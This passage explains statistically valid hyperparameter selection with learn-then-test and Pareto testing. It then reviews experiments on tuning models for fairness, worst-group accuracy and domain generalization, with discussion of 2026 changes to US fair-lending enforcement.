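Often the question is whether a configuration meets a limit. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, explain a method for answering it called learn-then-test, which Angelopoulos and colleagues developed. It has five steps:

1. Use any search method to produce a fixed list of candidates.
2. Score every candidate on a calibration set, which is new data that the search did not use.
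3. Calculate a p-value for each candidate. This is an upper bound on the chance of seeing a rate as low as the observed one if the true rate were above the limit.
4. Keep the candidates whose p-values are below a threshold that allows for the number of tests.
5. Choose any of the remaining candidates, for any reason.

For losses between 0 and 1, a simple p-value comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. With a limit of α, an observed rate of r below it and n independent cases, it is

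p = exp(−2n(α − r)²).

If r is at or above the limit, p is 1.

The threshold has to be strict because each test gives another candidate a chance to pass by luck. If 50 candidates all had true rates at the limit and each independently had a 10 percent chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 99.5 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable overall error by the number of tests. With 50 candidates and an overall error of 10 percent, a candidate passes only if its p-value is at most 0.002.

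Suppose the limit is 0.10 and one of the 50 candidates has an observed rate of 0.04. With 1,000 cases, p = exp(−7.2), or about 0.0007, and the candidate passes. With 300 cases, p = exp(−2.16), or about 0.12, and it fails. No candidate could pass with 300 cases, because even an observed rate of 0 would give p = exp(−6), or about 0.0025.

If each case is either a success or a failure, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution makes much better use of the data. If the true failure rate were 0.10, the chance of 12 or fewer failures in 300 cases would be about 0.0001, so the same candidate passes easily. It would still pass with up to 15 failures. Farzaneh and Simeone recommend the exact calculation for such data, and without it the test here would be useless.

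When the method works as intended, there is at least a 90 percent chance that all the candidates that passed meet the limit. The analyst can therefore pick the most accurate or the cheapest of them without weakening the guarantee. But their observed rates are still subject to selection bias. If the limit is 0.10 and the chosen candidate's observed rate is 0.04, the test supports only the claim that its true rate is below 0.10.

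Farzaneh and Simeone tested the method on a classifier for pictures of clothing, with 12 configurations, an error rate limit of 0.20 and an allowed failure probability of 20 percent. Over 100 random splits of the data, the configuration with the lowest observed error exceeded the limit 53 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for learn-then-test. In the one run they show in detail, with 10,000 calibration images, both approaches would pick the same model, with an error of 0.161. The large difference in how often they exceed the limit presumably comes from smaller samples. Learn-then-test can also return no configuration, in which case the limit is not exceeded.

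Fairness gaps need a different p-value because a gap between two groups is not an average over individual cases. Farzaneh and Simeone's general method derives the p-value from a confidence bound, so a candidate passes if the upper bound on its gap is below the limit. With approval rates near 0.5, a limit of 0.05 and a p-value threshold of 0.002, even a candidate with a measured gap of zero would need about 1,700 people in each group to pass.

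### Several limits and Pareto testing

A chatbot might have to meet limits on both attack success and over-refusal. A candidate's p-value is then the larger of the p-values for the two limits. If attack success gives 0.0007 and over-refusal gives 0.03, the candidate's p-value is 0.03, and it fails at a threshold of 0.002. The second limit needs no correction, because a candidate that breaks either limit can be accepted only if it wrongly passes the test for that limit.

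Bonferroni's threshold gets stricter with every added candidate, even one with almost no chance of passing. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this by testing the candidates in an order chosen beforehand, each at the full 10 percent level, and stopping at the first failure. It can pass an unacceptable candidate only if the first unacceptable one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 10 percent.

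*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) uses a Pareto front to choose the order in which to test configurations. The analyst splits the calibration data in two, uses the first part to find the front and rank its configurations from most to least likely to meet the limits, and then tests them in that order on the second part.

Suppose the lender has 700 cases and 50 candidates, and the best candidate again has an observed rate of 0.04. Hoeffding's formula gives it a p-value of about 0.006, which fails the 0.002 threshold for testing all 50. Pareto testing could instead use 350 cases to find and order the front. If the first candidate in the order has a rate of 0.04 on the other 350, its p-value is 0.08, which passes the 0.10 threshold. But if the order is bad and the first candidate fails, the procedure stops without accepting any candidate, however good the second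 one is.

Farzaneh and Simeone show why all the limits need to be tested together. They tuned software that divides a mobile network's capacity among its users, with a limit on average delay for each of two classes of traffic. When they tested only the first limit, the chosen configurations broke the second in 83 percent of runs, and when they tested only the second, the configurations broke the first in 87 percent. Pareto testing controlled both. Similarly, a team that tested a chatbot only for attack success could choose a configuration that refuses too many harmless requests.

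### Adding data and using automatic judges

A team whose candidate fails the test with 300 cases might want to collect more and test again. With ordinary p-values, this raises the chance of a false pass because the team gets several attempts. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a test that allows it, based on betting that the candidate is acceptable. The test keeps a running total that starts at 1. For a limit of 0.10, each success might multiply the total by 1.067 and each failure by 0.4. If the true failure rate is at or above the limit, the total does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 500 is at most 1 in 500, which is the same 0.002 threshold. With 12 failures in 300 cases, the total reaches about 2,000. The team can check the total after every case and stop at any point, as long as it sets the multipliers for each case before seeing the result.

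Labels are often the main expense, and the same monograph describes using an automatic judge to reduce the number needed. The judge scores many unlabelled cases, and a smaller set with human labels corrects its average error. The method also uses the data to set how much to rely on the judge. In one simulation with 80 labelled cases, a version that relied fully on the judge identified 94 percent of the acceptable configurations, compared with 59 percent for human labels alone. The simulated judge was accurate by design, so a real one would probably reduce labelling by less.

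### What a pass covers

Learn-then-test gives a guarantee for one metric on data like the calibration data. If customers start asking different questions or attackers find a new attack, the guarantee no longer applies. Farzaneh and Simeone list such shifts between calibration and deployment as an open problem.

The cases must also be independent, because treating disguised versions of the same prompt as separate cases makes the p-value too small. If an automatic judge labels the calibration data and nobody corrects its errors, the guarantee applies only to the judge's verdicts, not to the correct labels.

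An average can also hide a bad result for a small group. A chatbot with an overall failure rate of 4 percent could fail on 30 percent of prompts in a language that makes up a tenth of its traffic, and on about 1 percent of the rest. A separate limit on that language's failure rate would catch this, but only with enough calibration data in the language.

The method tests one trained model, so if the team retrains with the same hyperparameters but a new random seed, the new model needs its own test.

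## Tuning for fairness: what the experiments found

Perrone and colleagues tested their constrained search on the census income data, the German credit data and the COMPAS data on reoffending. They measured the fairness gap between men and women in the first two data sets, and between white defendants and everyone else in the third. On each data set they tuned random forests, neural networks, a linear model and boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before). They trained the models on 70 percent of the data, scored them on the other 30 percent and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

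With a limit of 0.05 on the gap in positive predictions between groups, Perrone and colleagues' method found its best random forest on the census data about five times as fast as random search. In the one run they show in detail, an ordinary search for accuracy never found a model that met the limit. Random search found some, but the best had an accuracy of 0.763, the same as predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000. Perrone and colleagues expect all three methods to reach similar results with enough trials, so they mainly measured a gain in speed.

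### Tuning against specialized methods

Perrone and colleagues also compared tuning to methods designed for fairness. FERM and a method by Zafar and colleagues both train a linear model under a fairness condition, but with different formulas. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to guess a person's group from the first model's predictions, and penalizes the first when the guesses succeed. SMOTE rebalances the training data, and a variant of FERM transforms the data before training. Each method had 100 tuning trials. The table shows the lowest validation error among models with a gap of at most 0.1. The two boosted-tree rows come from the 2020 study by Schmucker and colleagues, which used the same limit on two of the data sets.

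| Method | Census | German credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERM, linear model | 0.164 | 0.185 | 0.285 |
| Constrained search, linear model | 0.175 | 0.196 | 0.307 |
| SMOTE | 0.178 | 0.206 | 0.321 |
| Zafar and colleagues | 0.187 | 0.272 | 0.411 |
| FERM on transformed data | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.343 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.237 | 0.227 | 0.327 |
| Constrained search, boosted trees | 0.160 | | 0.313 |
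| Search for the whole front, boosted trees | 0.159 | | 0.310 |
| Same answer for everyone | 0.237 | 0.30 | about 0.45 |

A tuned ordinary linear model came within about one percentage point of FERM on two data sets and about two points on the third, and it beat every other method designed for linear models. On the census data, adversarial debiasing had the same error as a model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

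On the census data, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of search method. Switching from a linear model to boosted trees lowered the error by 1.5 points, while a search for the whole Pareto front did only 0.1 points better than a constrained search. On the COMPAS data, boosted trees were no better than the linear model.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The errors are the winners' validation scores, with no separate test set, so all of them are probably too low. The German credit validation set has only 300 people, which gives a measured gap a standard error of about 0.05, half the limit. The specialized methods also tended to return models with smaller gaps than the limit required, which may explain some of their extra error but did not count in their favor.

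Schmucker and colleagues also compared five multi-objective Bayesian methods with random search, using boosted trees on the census and COMPAS data. After 80 trials, all had fronts of very similar hypervolume. This doesn't necessarily contradict the fivefold speed-up, because the two studies measured different things. Schmucker and colleagues used a reference point of (1, 1), which makes hypervolume insensitive to gaps in the useful part of the front. For the loan models A, B and C from the first section, the hypervolume with that reference point is 0.852, and losing B would lower it only to 0.848. Losing B would matter far more to a lender with a limit of 0.12 on the fairness gap. Random search is a reasonable way to map a front roughly, but a constrained search is more useful when the limit is tight and few configurations meet it.

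### Regularization and the risk of uninformative models

Perrone and colleagues also examined which hyperparameters affect the fairness gap most. They ran 1,000 random trials for each combination of model and data set and used fANOVA, a method that estimates how much of the variation in a score comes from each hyperparameter. The most important hyperparameters were usually those that control regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. These were the maximum tree depth for random forests, the strength of the weight penalty for the linear model, and either a weight penalty or the number of trees for boosted trees. For neural networks, the most important was the initial learning rate. When the most important hyperparameter was fixed at its default, random trials on the census data produced fewer acceptable models.

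Their explanation starts with a linear model that sums weighted features and gives a positive prediction if the total is at least zero. Suppose the model uses gender as a feature, with a weight of w, and gender is unrelated to the other features. Switching a person's recorded gender then changes the total by w, which changes the prediction only if the total was within w of zero. A stronger penalty shrinks w, so switching gender changes fewer predictions.

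But the penalty shrinks every other weight too. As the penalty grows without limit, all the weights approach zero and everyone gets the same prediction, which satisfies every fairness definition in the paper. A tuned model might therefore have a small fairness gap only because it predicts less well.

One way to check a tuned model is to compare it with a weakened version of the accurate model. If a lender replaces a random share q of the accurate model's answers with one fixed answer, the fairness gap shrinks to (1 − q) times its original size, and accuracy moves a fraction q of the way toward that of the fixed answer. A tuned model with a small gap is worth having only if it is clearly more accurate than this mixture.

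The two random forests from the first section, with accuracies of 0.69 and 0.67 and gaps of 0.13 and 0.04, pass the check. About 55 percent of the defendants in the COMPAS data did not reoffend, so always predicting "won't reoffend" has an accuracy of about 0.55. Mixing that fixed answer into the first forest's predictions could also shrink the gap from 0.13 to 0.04, but only 31 percent of the forest's predictions would remain, and accuracy would fall to about 0.59. The second forest's accuracy is eight points higher than that.

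This does not make regularization safe in general. Random search on the census data returned a model no more accurate than always giving the same answer, and the limit on the gap did not reveal the problem. A team tuning for fairness should record the score of this constant baseline next to the selected model's, which requires no extra trials.

### Bank account fraud

*Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* tested tuning on more than 500,000 real applications for bank accounts in the European Union, about 1 percent of them fraudulent. The model had to catch as much fraud as possible while wrongly refusing at most 5 percent of legitimate applicants. The fairness score was the lowest wrongful-refusal rate of any age group divided by the highest, so 100 percent means equal rates. The search covered five kinds of model and how many legitimate applications to remove from the training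 data.

The paper's main result is a 111 percent increase in fairness with a 6 percent drop in performance. Both figures are relative changes between averages over 15 runs, measured on test data that the searches did not use.

| Search method | Fraud caught | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperband, accuracy only | 68.4% | 35.2% |
| Fairband, automatic weight | 64.0% | 74.2% |
| Random search, accuracy only | 68.1% | 45.0% |
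| Random search, equal weights | 62.6% | 68.6% |
| TPE, accuracy only | 68.5% | 33.7% |
| TPE, equal weights | 59.2% | 80.0% |

The fairness score more than doubled, from 35.2 to 74.2. Legitimate applicants in the worst-treated age group had been about 2.8 times as likely to be refused as those in the best-treated group, and afterwards they were about 1.35 times as likely. Fraud detection fell by 4.4 percentage points from 68.4 percent, a relative drop of about 6 percent.

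Random search also gained 23.6 points in fairness when it picked the winning configuration by a weighted sum of fraud detection and fairness instead of fraud detection alone. The loss in fraud detection was not statistically significant on test data. The two random searches differed only in how they picked the winner, so much of the benefit came from measuring fairness and using it to choose.

The fraud models also pass the mixing check. Suppose the accuracy-only model had a wrongful-refusal rate of 10 percent for the worst-treated group and 3.5 percent for the best-treated. Raising the fairness score to 74 by mixing in random decisions that refuse 5 percent of the time would mean replacing about three-quarters of the model's decisions. Fraud detection would then fall to about 21 percent, compared with 64 percent for the tuned models.

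According to the paper, the chosen models approved an average of 411 more legitimate older applicants a month than the accuracy-only models. At the data set's size and fraud rate, a drop of 4.4 points would let through roughly 37 more fraudulent accounts a month. The paper does not discuss the likely effect on younger applicants. If both models use the full 5 percent allowance for wrongful refusals, they refuse about the same total number of legitimate people, so approving more older applicants means refusing more younger ones. A bank could think this fairer, but it should not count the 411 approvals as a net gain.

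### Several fairness metrics at once

Robertson and colleagues compared their search, which optimizes accuracy and four fairness metrics together, with exponentiated gradient reduction. That method retrains a model many times, changing the penalty for each kind of error until the fairness gap is small enough, and combines the resulting models into a randomized classifier. The researchers ran ten trials for each of 12 combinations of data set and model. When fairness was measured by approval rates, the tuned models dominated in most trials for nine combinations. For equalized odds, the number of combinations is seven in the paper's text but eight in its table.

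The specialized method won all ten trials for random forests on the law school data, on both metrics. The setup of the comparison also gave tuning an advantage, because each search had 1,000 trials, while the specialized method started from only the most accurate configuration in each case. A front with many models has more chances to dominate a rival. Robertson and colleagues left out the census data because a single run of the specialized method took more than 24 hours. That runtime is a practical argument for tuning, but it is not evidence about which method gives better trade-offs.

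The law school case, in which an imagined university and its diversity committee choose an admissions model, also shows how much depends on the labels. The data covers nearly 30,000 applicants from the 1990s, labeled as qualified or not based on their first-year law school grades. Robertson and colleagues compared two random forests of similar accuracy, one from a search for equal approval rates and the other from a search on the individual metric.

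| | Equal approval rates | Individual metric |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants accepted | 13% | 8% |
| Gap in acceptance between Black and white applicants | 18 points | 23 points |

Robertson and colleagues report that the first model accepts more unqualified Black applicants. They use the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for the danger described earlier, that failing students' records seem to confirm a prejudice. The danger would be worse if the next admissions model were trained on those records, so the imagined committee moves some of its weight from approval rates to the individual metric.

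The study shows only that the two models differ in whom they accept. It does not measure the risk itself, because nobody followed any admitted students. The argument also relies too heavily on the labels. Only 1 percent of Black applicants in the data are labeled qualified, so at least 12 of every 13 whom the first model accepts are labeled unqualified, as are at least 7 of every 8 whom the second accepts. Neither model comes close to avoiding the supposed problem. Because no choice of weights can correct a bad label, a committee with these figures should first ask whether grades at that cutoff are a good measure of who belongs in law school.

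### One accurate model with group thresholds

A weakness of all these experiments is that none compares tuning with carefully applied post-processing. The simplest kind takes a trained model's scores and sets a different approval threshold for each group. *Promoting Fairness* dismissed post-processing as inherently suboptimal, comparing it to knowingly training a biased model and then correcting it. André Cruz, the paper's first author, later tested the idea with Moritz Hardt and reached the opposite conclusion.

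An invented example shows why adjusting thresholds can work so well. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. It approves 80 percent of good borrowers in group 1 but only 21 of the 30 good borrowers in group 2, or 70 percent. Six more people in group 2 have chances between 45 and 50 percent. Lowering the group's threshold to 45 percent approves all six, and on average 2.85 of them will repay. The true positive rate in group 2 rises to 79.5 percent, which almost closes the gap, and the lender makes only 0.3 more wrong decisions on average. As in the calculation by Dai and colleagues in the first section, moving a threshold changes the near-ties first, while a new hyperparameter setting changes decisions throughout the population, including some that were clear-cut.

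Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models in 11 test scenarios, using six data sets with 49,000 to 2.3 million people. The main tasks used US census surveys to predict income, employment, commuting time, health coverage and changes of address. They measured fairness by equalized odds, as the largest difference in true or false positive rate between any two of four racial groups. For each scenario they trained 20 kinds of model, 50 times each, with random hyperparameters. Four kinds were ordinary models, and the other 16 added a fairness method to one of them.

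According to Cruz and Hardt, earlier studies compared such methods in two misleading ways. Researchers usually applied post-processing until the gap was exactly zero, but allowed rival methods a small gap. They also gave different methods different underlying models, so a method could look good only because its underlying model made better predictions. *Promoting Fairness* has a version of the second problem. It included exponentiated gradient reduction in its search, but only on top of single decision trees, and the search always selected boosted trees instead.

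Unprocessing removes the second problem. It reverses the effect of a fairness method on a model's thresholds, to show how good the underlying scores are. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Train all 1,000 models for a task.
2. Unprocess each model by choosing the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy on validation data, ignoring fairness.
3. Pick the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing.
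4. Post-process that one model. For each permitted gap (0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on), find the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy within it.
5. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on test data.

Suppose model P has an accuracy of 0.82 and a gap of 0.30, while model Q, trained for fairness, has an accuracy of 0.78 and a gap of 0.10. Neither dominates the other. Unprocessing raises Q's accuracy only to 0.80, below P's 0.82, so P has the better scores. Post-processing P to a gap of 0.10 might give an accuracy of 0.79, and that version of P would dominate Q.

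In every scenario, the curve from the most accurate model matched or beat every other model's curve, within the margin of error. The other models included ordinary ones with random hyperparameters, which Cruz and Hardt used as a stand-in for fairness-aware tuning. They recommend taking the best available model and setting its thresholds by group. This has theoretical support from Hardt, Price and Srebro, who showed in 2016 that post-processing is close to optimal if a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions.

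Still, on three of the five main tasks, the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing was a boosted-tree model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation may have helped, since one such method took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees. They also cite findings that fairness conditions can reduce the harm from wrong labels. Either way, the fairness method helped by improving the model's scores, and the thresholds then set the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

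Cruz and Hardt chose not to use two of the data sets that supply most of the tuning evidence. They cite research that found measurement bias and leaked labels in the COMPAS data. The German credit data is small and dates from the 1970s, and errors in its coding make it impossible to recover a person's sex accurately. Perrone and colleagues used sex as the protected group in that data, so their fairness results on it may mean very little. Giovanelli, Pisano and Calegari (2026), in *HAMLET4Fairness*, tune whole sequences of data preparation and training steps for fairness to groups such as Black women, but they still test on the same three data sets as Perrone and colleagues, including COMPAS and German credit.

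### When a lender cannot use group thresholds

Setting thresholds by group requires knowing each applicant's group at the time of the decision. Perrone and colleagues object that this information may be unavailable and that using it invites legal challenges. *Promoting Fairness* adds that a company would have to ask every client about ethnicity or religion. Hyperparameter tuning, by contrast, needs group labels only for the people in the validation data.

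US lenders may not base lending decisions on characteristics such as race, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study based on interviews with people who work on fair lending. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that its risk models were miscalibrated, meaning that the same score implied different risks for different groups. Adding race and gender to the models would correct this, but the paper concludes that it would also violate fair lending laws. Setting a different threshold for each group would use the same information even more directly.

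Cruz and Hardt's main result compares tuning with an option that a lender in this position cannot use, but some of their other results are more relevant. Among the boosted-tree methods that act before or during training, exponentiated gradient reduction and FairGBM, a version of boosted trees with built-in fairness limits, had the best trade-offs. Methods that altered the data beforehand did poorly. These results suggest including training-time fairness methods in the search, with their settings as hyperparameters. Perrone and colleagues found that tuning the settings of Zafar and colleagues' method and of adversarial debiasing gave better acceptable models than leaving them untuned. They also found that constrained search usually needed fewer trials than random search to find these models.

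The result has other limits. Cruz and Hardt tested only equalized odds, and only on tabular data, where boosted trees probably come close to the best possible predictions. On images or text, a model's scores may be much further from ideal. Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2017 that post-processing can be far from optimal in specially constructed cases. Cruz and Hardt also chose hyperparameters at random instead of using a guided search. With the same number of trials, a guided search would probably find better ordinary models, though it would also find a more accurate model to post-process.

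Newer theoretical work by Wilms and Heitz, *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), covers more fairness metrics and every possible rule for making yes-or-no decisions from a given set of facts. For a wide range of group metrics, they prove that the rules on the Pareto front apply a threshold for each group to a person's probability of success. The front depends on the population, the costs and benefits of decisions, and the fairness metric, but not on whether the fairness method acts before, during or after training. A tuned model can therefore reach this front but not go beyond it.

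For some fairness metrics, the best rule rejects people with a high chance of success. Suppose a lender must equalize precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, and group 1's is higher than group 2's. The lender can narrow the gap by refusing some of group 1's safest applicants. Few people would call this fair, which is a reason to examine who gets rejected instead of relying on the fairness score.

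Wilms and Heitz also give an example in which a method that acts during training applied different thresholds to different groups without access to group membership. Other features can reveal a person's group, so a model optimized for a small gap may learn to use them. Tuning could have the same effect, because it favors models with small gaps. A model without group labels in its inputs might then satisfy a rule against using race while making much the same decisions as if it had used race.

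Their result lets a lender check how close a tuned model is to the best possible front. If it is close, more tuning is unlikely to help. Estimating the front requires only the distribution of success probabilities in each group, so an analyst can do it with validation data that includes group labels, without using the labels in any real decision. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, estimate the best trade-off available from a particular trained model. They also propose retraining a neural network's last layer with a separate constant for each group. Adding a constant to a group's scores is equivalent to lowering its threshold, so this method also requires knowing each person's group.

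### Searching for less discriminatory lending models

In US lending, the legal term for a model that performs as well with a smaller gap is a less discriminatory algorithm. The idea comes from disparate impact, a doctrine that forbids some policies with unequal effects even when nobody intended them. According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), a lender can be liable if a rejected applicant can produce a scoring model that is as accurate as the lender's and has a smaller gap in approval rates.

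Lenders' searches for such models closely resemble hyperparameter optimization. Some of the companies in *The Fair Lending Model* train thousands of candidates and choose the fairest whose performance is within 1 or 2 percent of the best. They limit the loss of accuracy and minimize the gap, which reverses Perrone and colleagues' formulation. Other companies' searches were much less thorough. Those interviewed blamed regulators for never explaining how to test for disparities, and one said there was still no "concrete, crispy, guidance".

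The choice of formulation can change which loan model a lender selects. A lender that accepted at most two more points of error than A would keep A and its gap of 0.20, because B has six more points of error. A lender that limited the gap to 0.12 would choose B. The first approach is easier to defend commercially, but it doesn't limit how unfair the chosen model can be.

A lender also needs to know when to stop searching, because training more models might always produce a fairer one. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as an optimal stopping problem: the lender keeps training models while the expected reduction in the gap is large enough. Suppose equally accurate models have gaps that vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of 10 models would be about 0.015 below the average, the best of 100 about 0.025 below, and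 the best of 1,000 about 0.032 below. The last 900 models would reduce the gap by only 0.007, and part of that reduction would be luck in the validation data.

The legal pressure to search for fairer models weakened sharply in 2026. The regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had referred to an "effects test" for unequal outcomes since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, issued a final rule, effective July 21, that removed the test. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported that the bureau would stop using disparate impact under the act. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's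 *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

Courts could still disagree with the new interpretation. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, calls it unclear whether they will. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups in Massachusetts sued to stop the changes, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported that this was the second lawsuit against the rule. The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* notes that courts have also read that law as forbidding disparate impact.

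US lenders still cannot base credit decisions on race or sex, so a lender that wants a narrower gap between groups cannot use the method that performed best in Cruz and Hardt's experiments. Federal regulators have mostly stopped asking lenders to look for alternatives. A lender can still tune for fairness, but that could also become risky if the Justice Department's argument against changing the racial balance in hiring were applied to lending. Recording each candidate model's error and gap would help the lender show that the model it chose predicts repayment as well as the alternatives.

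## Tuning for robustness and calibration

As in the bank fraud experiments, results depend heavily on the score used to choose the final configuration. For worst-group accuracy, that score can matter more than the training method.

### Worst-group accuracy

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) studies image classifiers that learn shortcuts. In the bird dataset Waterbirds, most waterbirds are pictured in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a model can score well on average by using the background. The worst group is waterbirds on land, which are 1.2 percent of the training images. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and the worst group is blond men, at 0.9 percent. On data with that mix, a model could misclassify every blond man and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

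Their method trains an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model on data that repeats those examples many times. On Waterbirds, 19 percent of the collected examples were waterbirds on land, so the second model was trained on far more of them. Neither stage needs group labels, but the researchers used group labels on the validation set to tune the method's two extra hyperparameters, the length of the first training and the number of repeats.

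They then retuned the method by average validation accuracy, and did the same for two rival methods. CVaR DRO concentrates on the training examples with the highest loss, and Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
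|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | | 72.6% | | 47.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

On Waterbirds, tuning Just Train Twice for worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy raised its worst-group accuracy by 24 points. When both methods were tuned for the worst group, Just Train Twice beat ordinary training by 14 points on that group. All three specialized methods had lower worst-group accuracy when tuned for average accuracy than ordinary training did when tuned for the worst group. Tuning for the average typically led to weaker weight penalties and longer training, which let the models fit the shortcut. However, Just Train Twice had lower average accuracy than ordinary training on CelebA, at 88.0 percent compared with 95.6 percent.

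On Waterbirds, the method worked as well with 119 labeled validation images as with the full 1,199, but with about 60 images, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 76.0 percent. Sixty images split evenly over four groups would leave 15 per group, and an accuracy of 85 percent measured on 15 images has a standard error of about 9 points.

Recent work confirms that tuning for the worst group can make its results worse when samples are small. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) compares tuning for worst-group loss with tuning for total loss. With 26,000 training points, tuning for the worst group improved worst-group results, but with 260 it gave one method a larger worst-group loss than tuning for total loss did. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), minority groups in the validation data were so small that even the average of the group accuracies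 was unreliable. On one version of CelebA, selecting by that average led to a model that generalized worse than another candidate.

### When the validation data have no group labels

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 data sets of images, text and medical records. On six of the data sets, they compared rules for when to stop training if the groups are unlabeled. They measured how far each rule fell short of an oracle that always picks the best worst-group accuracy.

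| Rule for choosing the model | Average loss in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 points |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 2.7 points |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 points |

Worst-class accuracy is a model's accuracy on the class it handles worst, such as blond or not blond. It requires only the ordinary class labels, and it works well when the neglected group belongs to a neglected class. Only 15 percent of the CelebA training images show blond people, so a model that fails on blond men tends to have low accuracy on the blond class as a whole. Even so, selecting models by worst-class accuracy lost 5.0 points on CelebA.

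Worst-class accuracy can fail as a selection metric when a small group sits inside a large, easy class. Suppose each class has 950 typical images and 50 unusual ones. One model gets 99 percent of the typical images and 50 percent of the unusual ones right, for a class accuracy of 96.6 percent. Another gets 96 percent of the typical images and 80 percent of the unusual ones right, for a class accuracy of 95.2 percent. Worst-class accuracy is higher for the first model, although its accuracy on the unusual images is 30 points lower.

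Yang and colleagues also found that, on representative data sets, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Tuning for worst-group accuracy alone can therefore cause more false alarms for some class. A system that screens chest X-rays for disease, for example, could send many healthy people for further tests. Requiring a minimum worst-case precision would keep the search away from such models.

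Model selection still often relies on group labels. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), every method compared uses them to select the final model, including methods that train without them. This makes the comparison fair but gives little evidence of how the methods would perform if no group labels were available. For that case, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses worst-class accuracy, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tunes on the worst accuracy among inferred groups.

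Another approach avoids having to tune when the first training run stops, which would otherwise require group labels. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trains an ordinary model to the end, perturbs its training inputs slightly and notes which predictions flip. Examples that contradict the shortcut flip far more often, so the second training run can give them more weight. Without any group labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, against 85.8 percent with true labels. The five-point shortfall is small, but it comes from one well-studied data set, and a team without labels could not measure it on its own data.

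### Data from a new source

A model may also have to work on data from a hospital, camera or city that contributed no training data. Each source is called a domain, and domain generalization is the task of predicting well on an unseen one. Tuning for this task is difficult because the ideal validation data don't exist yet.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training algorithms on seven image data sets. For each algorithm and each held-out domain they tried 20 random configurations, repeating the whole study three times, for a total of 45,900 networks. They chose among the configurations in three ways:

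- Pooled validation sets aside some examples from every training domain and picks the configuration with the highest accuracy on all of them together.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains a model without one of the training domains, scores it on that domain, repeats this for each domain and averages the results.
- Oracle selection uses validation data from the test domain itself. Nobody could do this for a truly unseen domain, so it serves only as a reference.

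The table shows three algorithms' average accuracy on the unseen domains and their ranks among the nine. Ordinary training minimizes average error. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is designed to learn features on which the same final classifier works in every domain, and MMD pushes the features of different domains toward the same distribution.

| Algorithm | Pooled validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
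|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 (3rd) | 63.8 (4th) | 68.9 (6th) |
| IRM | 66.0 (8th) | 62.9 (6th) | 69.2 (2nd) |
| MMD | 66.8 (tied 4th) | 64.7 (1st) | 69.4 (1st) |

Tuning IRM with the oracle and ordinary training with pooled validation would show a 2.2-point gain for IRM, although the two differ by at most one point when tuned under the same rule. No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point under any rule.

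IRM rose from eighth to second almost entirely because of Colored MNIST, a synthetic set of handwritten digits in which the relationship between image and label changes from domain to domain. Its accuracy there was 51.8 percent with pooled validation and 70.2 percent with the oracle. On the other six data sets, IRM's average accuracy was lower than that of ordinary training under both rules. The selection rule mattered most where the training domains were a poor guide to the test domain, and a rule that cannot use test-domain data has the least useful information in those cases.

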